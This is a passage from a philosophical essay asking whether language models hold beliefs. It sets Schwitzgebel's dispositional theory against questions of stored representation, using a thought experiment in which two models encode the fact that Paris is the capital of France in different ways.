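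Chalmers would also allow *generalised* attitudes, to avoid arguments about whether machines have minds. Even a thermostat could have such attitudes towards the temperature. This is convenient for engineers, but the standard for having these attitudes is too low to help a defender of stored knowledge, since nobody doubts that a language model has at least as much going on inside it as a thermostat.

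### Two models with the same beliefs

Imagine two models that match the stereotype for believing that Paris is the capital of France equally well. In one, a single part of the weights supports every use of the fact. In the other, a separate part supports each use, and long training has made these parts agree. On Schwitzgebel's theory, both models believe that Paris is the capital to the same degree. Even if the second model's weights hold only dispositions, a critic who accepts the theory can't deny for that reason that the model has the belief.

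Like Evans's two speakers, the models would still differ in how they respond to damage and retraining. These are also differences in disposition, but they aren't part of anyone's stereotype of a believer. We don't ask which of Cynthia's abilities would survive a stroke when we decide whether she believes there is beer in her fridge.

The theory therefore separates two questions that the phrase "only dispositions" conflates. The first is whether a model believes something, which may depend entirely on what it is disposed to do, and perhaps to feel. The second is whether its weights represent what it believes, which depends on how they produce those dispositions. A defender of stored knowledge must therefore show more than that the model has beliefs, and a critic can't rule out those beliefs by showing that the same weights contribute to many different dispositions.

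The answers might still affect each other. In the discussion below the 2022 post, Schwitzgebel grants that if Mandelbaum's account of the mind's architecture were perfectly correct, there would be stronger scientific reasons to call the stored items "beliefs".
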